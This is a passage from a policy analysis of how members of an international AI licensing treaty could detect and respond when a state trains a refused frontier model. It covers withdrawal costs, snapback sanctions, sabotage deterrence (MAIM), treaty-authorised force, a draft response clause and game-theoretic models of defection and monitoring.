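A might do the same, giving notice to get its refused run approved. If the international body treats the notice as final, it may lose a member that wanted to negotiate, but if it gives way, the next refused state will also give notice. It could offer a faster review to any refused state and nothing extra to one that has given notice.

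### What leaving costs, and who comes back

*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that leaving an international organisation damages a state's reputation and its later cooperation with others. The argument is that states use such organisations to make their promises believable, so investors and other governments may treat an exit as backing out of a commitment. The effect is hard to isolate because states often leave during wars, revolutions or changes of government, any of which could put off investors without an exit.

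Finke expects that if the members of an AI agreement cannot physically stop one another, great powers will face only minor material penalties and will comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which he considers uncertain. If A believes that the refused model will make it far less dependent on others, the threat of a bad reputation will deter it less just when deterrence is needed.

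About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States has left UNESCO and come back twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. Returns are good for most organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise them to stay open to returning members. But if states were sure that A would readmit them, they would risk less by leaving, which is another reason to make returning states submit their new models for licensing.

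An exit does not usually end the organisation either. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that the two are generally linked. In a later brief, they make an exception for founding members, whose departure raises the risk. An AI agreement built around the United States and China would have two founders that matter far more than the other members, so the average across 534 organisations is a poor guide to what would happen if either left.

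### Why exits understate deterrence

All of these studies and most of the cases above look at states that left or threatened to leave. A count of exits omits states that considered leaving but were deterred.

Studying only the governments that left a treaty can make penalties look weaker than they are. Suppose ten governments would each gain 45 units by leaving, and the penalties they expect range from 10 units for the first to 100 for the last, in steps of 10. Four leave, and the other six stay because their penalties would exceed the gain. The average penalty is 55 across all ten governments but only 25 among the four that left, so someone who studied only those four would wrongly conclude that penalties are low and do not deter.

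Both states left when they had little punishment to fear. When Japan left the whaling convention, it gave up an expensive Antarctic hunt and faced mostly complaints. The United States left the ABM Treaty when Russia was in no position to punish it and wanted a new agreement. Neither case shows what would have happened to a state that expected heavy sanctions, because such a state would probably have stayed. The penalties in these cases are therefore closer to a lower bound on what treaties can threaten than to an average.

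This argument is limited because most members of most treaties have no wish to leave, so their staying isn't evidence of deterrence. If the ten governments had each gained only 5 units from leaving, all ten would have stayed, even the one that expected a penalty of only 10. A strict treaty may also have discouraged the states most likely to defect from joining. Low exit numbers could result from strong deterrence, weak temptation or a careful choice of members, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

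A better study would start by listing the times an international body refused something a member badly wanted, then record how many members complied, how many left and how many went ahead anyway. The Whaling Commission alone would supply several cases, including members that accepted the moratorium and stopped hunting. News reports rarely cover a government quietly accepting a refusal, so the researchers would have to look for the compliant states in the organisations' own records.

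## Choosing the response when a run goes ahead

Suppose State A starts the refused run on its declared cluster without waiting for a withdrawal to take effect. The other members then have about 100 days to learn of the run, establish that it is the one the international body refused, decide on a response and carry it out. These steps took 135 days on the earlier calendar. Better drafting can save some of that time, but the responses that members can agree on most quickly barely affect the run, and those that could stop it are the hardest to justify.

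### Learning of the run and proving what it is

Any inspectors at the cluster will know about an open breach on the first day. To detect secret runs, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on members' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would have to offer asylum. Their draft also requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If A is one of those two, an engineer's report about A's secret run would go to A's government. The Technical Body must protect the engineer's identity, but the details of the report might give it away. A treaty should keep such a report from the accused state at least until inspectors reach the site.

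Even on a declared cluster, A could claim that its chips are running existing models for customers, or training smaller models that need no licence. Inspectors with access can test this by comparing the code in the refused application, which they already have, with what the cluster is running, and by rerunning some of the work A has declared. They can also measure traffic between the chips, since training with 2025 methods needs far more of it than running a finished model. Outsiders can observe little beyond electricity use and heat, and probably can't tell one training run from another.

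Under the draft, if the Technical Body cannot verify what AI hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off and inspectors must confirm that it stays off. If a licensing treaty had the same rule, the other members would only have to show that A had shut out the inspectors and left the cluster on, not that the hidden run was the refused one. Showing this might take a few days.

### Fast deadlines and a veto

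If State B complains on the first day of the run, the draft requires an acknowledgment within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, both counted from the complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows up to ten days for an explanation, but they think even five may be too long.

B can then ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council calls for one, A has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. If the Council acted on day six, inspectors could be inside on day seven, with about 93 per cent of the training left.

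But the Council has no deadline for acting, and A must also approve the inspectors. The Technical Body would keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid arguments about names, but this helps only if A has approved enough of them beforehand. The Council's consensus rule is a larger problem. If A sits on the Council, it can block inspections, findings of a violation, demands that it give up hardware, calls for sanctions and recommendations of force.

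Taking away A's vote would not work well on a council of two, because B would then judge its rival alone. A larger council could bar both the accuser and the accused from voting. Or the treaty could let the standing panel establish the facts and have penalties follow automatically from its finding, without a vote. The UN Security Council once set up a similar arrangement for Iran.

### Snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and provided for lifting UN sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators reversed the vote:

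1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
2. If no member of the Council proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint. Like any such resolution, this one needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it after 30 days, the old sanctions return.

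A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

Britain, France and Germany lodged a complaint on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the mechanism was due to expire. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the Council's fifteen votes, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

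Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments' complaint was void because those governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its dispute procedure. On 18 October, Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that the resolution had expired. The European Union had restored its own sanctions by then, but Iran kept two of its most important partners.

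Snapback removed the veto over the decision, but each government could still refuse to carry the decision out. If A has powerful allies, they will probably dispute the procedure too, so the treaty should define it clearly, including who may complain. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, and it had no effect at the UN.

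Thirty days is also nearly a third of A's run. The drafters could shorten the period, but under Resolution 2231 a complainant needed only to believe that there had been a serious violation, and B should not be able to trigger penalties against its main rival so easily. Requiring a quick finding by the panel would use up some of the time saved, but it would protect A from an invented complaint.

### What each response would do to the run

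These ratings are rough judgements, and they assume that A trains on its own chips at home:

| Response | Speed | Reversible? | Cost to those who impose it | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend A's vote and access to reports | Same day | Yes | Low | None |
| Stop supplying chips | Days | Mostly, though A may develop its own suppliers | Lost sales | Little |
| Cut off cloud access | Hours or days | Yes | Lost customers | None directly |
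| Impose broad sanctions | Weeks or months | In law, but lost trade may not return | High if A is a large economy | None directly |
| Rivals resume their own runs | Days if their chips are ready | No, once they have a model | More danger for everyone | None, but A's lead shrinks |
| Sabotage | Days if prepared; otherwise much longer | Partly | Possible retaliation | Delay |
| Military force | Days if prepared | No | Possible war | May end it |

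General treaty law provides a basis for suspending duties towards A. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and A. Any party other than A can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of this. B would have a good argument that A's run frees B to train as well.

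The procedure is slow, however. Under Article 65, B must notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object, which is almost as long as A's run. B could claim special urgency, but if A objected, the two would still have to seek a peaceful settlement. A treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60, so the drafters can write a faster procedure. They should also list the duties that members may suspend. B can safely stop sending A confidential reports, but if it also expelled the inspectors who monitor it, A and everyone else would have to guess what B was training.

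The usual proposal for a penalty is to cut off the supply of chips, as in Belfield's import ban. Scher and colleagues propose that members refuse by default to sell AI chips to any non-member. This gives a state a strong reason to join and stay, but A already has the chips for this run. A cut-off would mainly limit how widely A could use the finished model and how soon it could train a successor. The penalty would grow with time, because AI chips typically last only a few years.

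Scher and colleagues also raise the possibility of barring non-members from renting chips in member countries or using AI models hosted there. This would work sooner against A, because its companies may depend on rented capacity abroad for ordinary work while its best cluster is busy with the run that was refused approval. But cloud companies in member countries would lose customers, including some who would never trust foreign providers again.

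Rivals could resume their own runs. If B had an equally large cluster ready and started on day 20, it would finish on day 120, so A's lead from the refused run would last less than three weeks. This might deter A more than a fine would, because A says it is afraid of falling behind. But if the body refused A's run because the model might be dangerous, B's run would soon produce a second model that might be dangerous.

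### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

The best evidence on sanctions comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) combines a statistical analysis of which states sought nuclear weapons with a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions. It also examines the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied heavily on the United States for their security.

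Miller found that sanctions imposed since the late 1970s, when Congress made them much more likely by writing them into law, have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way. But the threat of sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. The states that started anyway were mostly isolated and had less to lose, so looking only at them understates deterrence, as does counting only treaty exits. NPT membership also grew in the same period, among other changes, so the threat of sanctions may not be the only reason states held back.

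Once A has started training, it resembles the states that sanctions failed to stop. If the others agree on sanctions on day 60, A's government has probably already allowed for them and has only 40 days to wait. Members should therefore put the penalties into their own laws before any refusal. Even then, A might expect an exemption. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, then resumed it two years later to get its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

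The finding also applies poorly if A is the United States. Miller measured a state's vulnerability by its dependence on the US government, and no other government has comparable leverage over the United States.

### Authorising force in the treaty

Under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or group is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so the member should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies or when time is short.

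The member must publish a statement that explains the purpose of its action, identifies the targets and commits to stopping once the stated conditions are met. It must limit civilian harm and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council reviews it afterwards. In MIRI's summary, members must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-members.

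Some of these limits are weak. Time is always short when a run takes 100 days, so states could routinely use the exception to avoid trying sanctions first. The attacking state judges its own evidence, which makes the right to attack almost as self-judging as a supreme-interests clause. If the attacker sits on the Council, it can also veto a finding against itself, just as a defector on the Council can veto a collective response.

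The list of forbidden pretexts omits the most likely one, which is commercial and technological advantage. B would gain that advantage by destroying A's best cluster, even if it sincerely feared the model. No public statement would let the other members tell the two motives apart.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will act against a threat to their survival whatever the treaty allows. Most agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. Stating it makes the threat of force clearer to a potential defector and lets the treaty set some limits on its use. This is a fair argument for limits but a less persuasive one for authorising the attacks.

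The legal basis is doubtful as well. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an attack, but the traditional test, from the 1840s, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run is at least two steps away from an armed attack, because A would still have to finish the model and then decide to use it against someone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying it would produce material for nuclear bombs, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

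The treaty might make a strike on a member lawful if joining counts as consent. But A would probably say it had withdrawn its consent, and a non-member would never have given any. A treaty also cannot override the Charter's ban on force, since Charter duties take priority over other agreements.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that need not depend on a treaty. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that project as a threat to its survival. They want to build on this with a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state races for superintelligence because each expects its rivals to disable its project. Responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and eventually threats against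 targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

Critics object that MAIM has no clear trigger. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggested fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a developer can approach this gradually, without ever taking a step big enough to justify sabotage. States would also need inspections to tell when a rival had crossed the line, and under MAIM they would use the threat of sabotage to get those inspections.

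Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. They note that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But this is weak evidence, because perhaps no rival has wanted to.

Dual-key approval would solve much of this problem, since a refusal names a particular run and inspectors may already be at the cluster. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and a refused run meets the ones about red lines better than the others:

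| MIRI's condition | A's refused run |
|---|---|
| A cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Mostly met, though A might split the work into smaller runs |
| Others can monitor the line | Met while inspectors have access |
| Others can communicate the line clearly | Met, since the refusal is a formal decision |
| The threatening state is able to act | Uncertain, because sabotage may only delay the run |
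| It is willing to act | Doubtful if A has nuclear weapons |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Depends on how much A values the model |
| A responds to costs and benefits | Probably met |

MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a project, because a developer can go back to a version of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

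Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Delay might also be more useful under a treaty than MIRI's argument implies. If each attack set A back ten days, four of them would push the end of the run to day 140, just past the 135 days the other members need. But B would have had to prepare the attacks in advance, and A might have prepared its defences.

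Better defences for AI projects could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. An approval body would find that hard to reconcile with its other duties. Belfield, for example, wants frontier developers to protect their models from thieves, eventually including other states' intelligence services, and some of those protections would also keep out saboteurs.

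Another problem is that a state that stops its project loses it, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). A ends up without a model whether it obeys the refusal or disobeys and B wrecks the run. A might as well try, then, unless the sabotage is nearly certain to succeed or adds some further loss.

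Hendrycks and Khoja reply that A would have to spend heavily on protecting the run, leaving less for training. Early, limited sabotage would also show that B was serious. If A still continued, B would be surer of A's intentions and more justified in taking stronger measures. This would give A more reason not to try, but A might still think the run worthwhile if it believed that the model would decide its future.

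Rehman and colleagues fear that a state could escalate by attacking too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. They are right that B would consider sabotage even if nobody had invented MAIM. But a government that has planned an attack and announced the conditions for it may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is poor.

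Other researchers would rather make states less afraid of losing a race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. If B expected to survive A's lead and recover from it, B would have less reason to attack within the 100 days.

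### When the defector has nuclear weapons

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but A probably would have them, and it might treat a strike on its most valuable cluster as the start of a war.

Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept limited military action once they understand the threat from superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Both arguments depend on the possibility that the run will let one country dominate the rest or produce an AI nobody can control. An approval body will refuse many runs for lesser reasons, such as poor security or an unfinished safety test, and no government is likely to risk nuclear war over those.

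If a licensing treaty threatened force after every refusal, most of its threats would therefore be bluffs. Drafters who borrow from Scher and colleagues should also drop the presumption that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, because it would make an airstrike seem justified when a run goes ahead after being refused for poor security.

### A response clause for State A

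The following draft uses snapback's reversed vote and the standing panel. The numbers are placeholders.

> 1. Any Party may complain to the standing panel that a refused run has started. The panel shall decide within ten days. If the international body cannot verify what a declared cluster is doing and the cluster remains switched on, the panel shall presume that the run is under way.
> 2. From the day of the finding, the Party in breach has no vote and receives no confidential information. The other Parties shall stop supplying it with AI chips and renting it computing power.
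> 3. The sanctions in the Annex take effect 15 days after the finding, unless two-thirds of the other Parties vote to postpone them. The complaining Party may not vote.
> 4. If the run is still under way 30 days after the finding, any other Party may start one run that uses no more compute, with inspectors present.
> 5. These measures end when the Party in breach stops the run and places every version of the model under the joint control of that Party and the international body.
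> 6. Before joining, each Party shall pass the laws needed to apply this Article.
> 7. This Article does not authorise the use of force.

If B complains on day one, the panel must decide by day 11 and the sanctions start by day 26. B may begin its own run on day 41, so A has about six weeks to stop before it loses most of its head start. Countries friendly to A could refuse to apply the sanctions, as Russia and China did with Iran, but they could not stop B from training.

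Paragraph 4 is probably the strongest deterrent in the draft, and also the most dangerous. When the international body refuses a run because the model might escape its developers' control, it could disable paragraph 4, since a second such model would add to the danger. But A would then have less to fear from defying the refusals that matter most. For those runs, the other members would need control over the chips before A started, because nothing else in the clause is likely to stop the training in time.

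## Estimating whether defection pays

Even if the other members had all these responses ready, State A might still start the run, because it might expect to gain more from the model than it would lose. Drafters can write this comparison as a formula. Several of its terms are guesses, so drafters cannot use it to predict what A will do, but they can use it to see which parts of a treaty deter A most and how small an error would undo that deterrence.

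### The terms

Suppose the international body has refused A's run, and count complying with the refusal as worth zero. Every other figure is then a gain or a loss compared with complying. Defection pays when

*qV* > *drL* + *sR* + *qH*

On the left, *q* is the chance that A finishes the run and *V* is what the model is then worth to A. The right side adds up three losses. The first is a penalty *L*, which the others impose only if they detect the run (probability *d*) and then follow through (probability *r*). The second is the loss *R* that A suffers if rivals resume their own frontier runs (probability *s*), since A's lead would shrink and the rivals' models might be dangerous too. The third is the harm *H* that A expects to suffer from its own model through an accident, theft or loss of control. *H* is also multiplied by *q* because A suffers this harm only if it finishes the run.

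*L* is narrower here than in the calculation for the emergency exception, where it covered everything A would lose by an open breach.

The formula assumes that A's government weighs each outcome by its probability. A leader who can't bear the thought of falling behind State B might gamble on defection even when the formula shows that complying is better.

### State A's sum

These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. A has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a model worth 100. The others have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of imposing a penalty of 80. Rivals have a 70 per cent chance of resuming, which would reduce A's payoff by 60. A expects harm of 10 from the model.

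| Case | Expected gain | Penalty | Rivals' runs | Harm | Total cost | Does defection pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5, *L* = 80 | 80 | 36 | 42 | 8 | 86 | No |
| *r* = 0.3, *L* = 80 | 80 | 21.6 | 42 | 8 | 71.6 | Yes |
| *r* = 1, *L* = 30 | 80 | 27 | 42 | 8 | 77 | Yes |

With a penalty of 80, the break-even value of *r* is about 0.42. If A thinks the others are less likely than that to follow through, it should start the run.

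The last row describes a great power that the others cannot hurt much, so even a penalty it is certain to face would not deter it. This is a realistic worry for a treaty modelled on MIRI's draft, because Scher and colleagues aim its non-proliferation measures, beginning with export controls on chips, mainly at states outside the agreement.

The great power's decision would change if *s* rose from 0.7 to just above 0.75, so a slightly more credible threat from rivals can deter it even though a penalty that was certain to be imposed would not. Lowering *q*, A's chance of finishing, also works. If locked chips or foreign hosting brought *q* below about 0.47, the prospect of rivals resuming would deter A without any penalty.

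Detection by itself does not make defection less attractive. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which gives states information, from enforcement, which changes what a defector can expect. In the formula, *d* matters only because it multiplies *r* and because rivals are unlikely to respond to a run they do not know about.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The table below starts from the first case and changes one term at a time until defection pays.

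| Term | Value used | Defection pays if it is | Basis for an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of finishing | 0.8 | Above 0.87 | A has the chips; evidence on sabotage is thin |
| *V*, value of the model | 100 | Above 107.5 | Guess |
| *d*, chance of detection | 0.9 | Below 0.75 | Fairly good for a declared cluster, poor for a secret one |
| *r*, chance of a penalty | 0.5 | Below 0.42 | Several cases, all from other treaties |
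| *L*, size of the penalty | 80 | Below 67 | Observed costs of exit, probably biased low |
| *s*, chance that rivals resume | 0.7 | Below 0.6 | Very few cases |
| *R*, loss from rivals' runs | 60 | Below 51 | Guess |
| *H*, harm from the model | 10 | Below 2.5 | Guess; experts disagree |

The cases are most useful for estimating *r*, though they suggest different values. The Security Council took almost four years to impose sanctions after North Korea's second notice, but sanctions on Iran returned 30 days after a complaint. The difference suggests that *r* depends heavily on whether members must vote to impose a penalty or vote to stop one. Past exits give only a rough lower bound for *L*.

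The chance of detection looks high only because A is using a cluster that inspectors already watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and no existing treaty provides a detection rate for that kind of effort to evade AI verification.

The terms also depend on one another, which the table doesn't show. If rivals resume only when they detect A's run, *s* falls in proportion to *d*, and defection is worthwhile once *d* drops below about 0.83 rather than 0.75.

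Small errors in the estimates can change whether defection pays. If every term is 10 per cent more favourable to A than in the first case, the gain exceeds the cost by about 29. If every term is 10 per cent less favourable, the cost exceeds the gain by about 42. Nobody can estimate the value of an untrained model to within 10 per cent, so a drafter should not rely on a treaty that deters A by a margin of only 6.

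### When the game continues

The formula treats the refusal as a single decision, but A and B expect to deal with each other for years. Game theorists analyse such relationships as repeated games, in which a player who cheats can lose cooperation later.

The letters have new meanings here. In each round, *T* is the payoff to a state that defects while the other complies, *R* is the payoff when both comply, and *P* is the payoff when neither does, with *T* > *R* > *P*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.

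Suppose each state complies until the other defects and then never complies again. A state that always complies gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A state that defects gets *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. This factor reflects both the delay before the next round and the chance that there will be one. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a payoff 100 days away keeps nearly 99 per cent of its value, so delay alone leaves δ well above 0.5. If A also thinks the treaty has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing by then whatever A does, δ falls to about 0.59. A leader near the end of a term may discount the future even more.

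This reasoning depends on the defector needing the other state's cooperation later. Suppose instead that a single successful run might end the competition, leaving the defector with 5 in every later round because nobody can punish it. The required discount factor rises with the chance of that outcome:

| Chance that one defection ends the competition | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
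| 25 per cent | 0.67 |
| 40 per cent | 0.83 |
| 50 per cent or more | No value below 1 is enough |

At 50 per cent, patience stops helping, because a patient government cares more about future dominance as well as future punishment. The others then have to stop the run or reduce the value of the prize before A finishes.

It is uncertain whether any model would end the competition. If an ordinary frontier model gave A a lead of a few months, B could still punish A in later rounds. The threat of lost cooperation should therefore deter A most after routine refusals and least when A thinks the refused run could settle the rivalry.

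### Deeper agreements need larger penalties

Some scholars think enforcement matters little because states mostly keep their treaties without it. On this view, which Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes helped develop, most violations come from vague texts, weak administrations or changed conditions, and the remedy is discussion and technical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that this record of compliance reflects which treaties states choose to sign. They compare it to judging school orchestras by their mistakes, when an orchestra that stops rehearsing can keep its record by playing easier music.

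"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calls a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. Its example is two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty, and that discount each future period by about 5 per cent. To deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, the punishment must last two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get larger.

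To deter a violation, a penalty must make the violator lose at least as much as it gains from the violation. That gain can exceed the harm to other members, so a treaty that limits them to retaliation equivalent to the harm may deter too little.

Downs and colleagues find that many arms agreements required little. The second SALT agreement, for instance, let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. By contrast, when world trade rules became more demanding, governments also made penalties harder to block. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF and START treaties required deep cuts with little enforcement, but doubt that these are good counterexamples, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

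An approval treaty would constrain governments only slightly on most runs but severely on a few. If the body approved nineteen runs out of twenty, compliance would look excellent for years, but there would be almost no evidence of what A would do when the body refused the twentieth. Drafters should therefore base the size of the penalties on the refusal they expect a government to resent most, and ignore the average case.

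### What models of an AI race assume

Formal models of AI races reach opposite conclusions, largely because they treat harm from the technology differently.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows progress, so a state that pauses alone loses security, and both states reduce safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the security function, which includes no penalty and no harm from the state's own model, leaving only the response of rivals on the right side of A's formula.

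*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a disaster, and finds that its size makes no difference to the decision to deploy. The contrast is with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *I* the cost of the strike and *D* the destruction from retaliation. The prize has to reach

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

before striking pays. If π is 0.5 and *I* is 10, doubling *D* from 100 to 200 raises that threshold from 120 to 220. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff usually survives. In the AI model, a state that waits does nothing to make disaster less likely, and it ends up dominated by whoever gets there first.

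For A, *H* therefore counts only the harm that A can avoid by complying. If B will soon train an equally dangerous model anyway, complying barely reduces the danger to A, and *H* falls towards zero. Fear of the technology deters A from defecting only if A believes that the treaty is also restraining B.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when an agreement between two powers that relied on their proposed chip devices would be stable. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race as equal to catastrophe, both worth 0. Once one side detects a defection, both race. Defecting is then a bad idea if

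*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1

where *U* is the value of winning, *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. They suggest that *U* is at most 1.5, because states may not value dominance much more than security, and that *p* is at least 10 per cent. For *p* they rely partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, the agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent.

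They think quick detection could keep the chance that low. But the result is sensitive to *U*. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 per cent, unless the risk of catastrophe rises to about a third. They also admit that states would probably prefer defeat by another country to destruction by AI, which makes racing more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent.

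State A is a hard case for this argument because it starts ahead and, on the earlier calendar, finishes 35 days before the others can act. Its government might well estimate its chance of winning at above 74 per cent, so fast detection would have to come with a fast response.

### How long the others have to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes response time in its game-theoretic model. Two states, one six months ahead of the other, consider pausing frontier development. They first agree on how much monitoring to fund, then each either complies or secretly advances. If monitoring exposes cheating in time, the other state may restart its own programme. If detection comes too late, the cheating state has already broken out and can no longer be punished.

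Gan gives a state 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for mutual compliance and 1.0 for a race. A state will comply if the chance of timely detection is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0)

or about 32 per cent. This has the same form as the condition for the discount factor, with the chance of catching the cheat in time in place of patience. Deterrence therefore does not need near-certain detection. But it does not make the others safe either, since at that threshold a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

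The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause because both states keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Detecting a faster programme in time takes more monitoring, and by about month 19 the states would no longer pay for enough of it. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until about month 32, while doubling it means the agreement can never start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost.

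Gan has no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism is more convincing because it requires only that chips accumulate while capability stands still. A licensing treaty would face the same problem if it let A keep buying chips after a refusal, because penalties would eventually come too late.

### Monitoring that a state can accept

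A high value of *d* requires A to admit inspectors, and A may have good reasons to refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that might arm and another that monitors it. In the model, any deal requires inspections that reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or arm.

If inspections gave the monitoring state no military advantage, a deal would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the arming state could open itself completely to inspection. Cheating would then lead to the same contest as having no deal, and both sides would prefer to avoid the cost of that contest. Coe and Vaynman say this holds even if the new weapon would be decisive and the response slow.

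The historical cases support the trade-off. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections.

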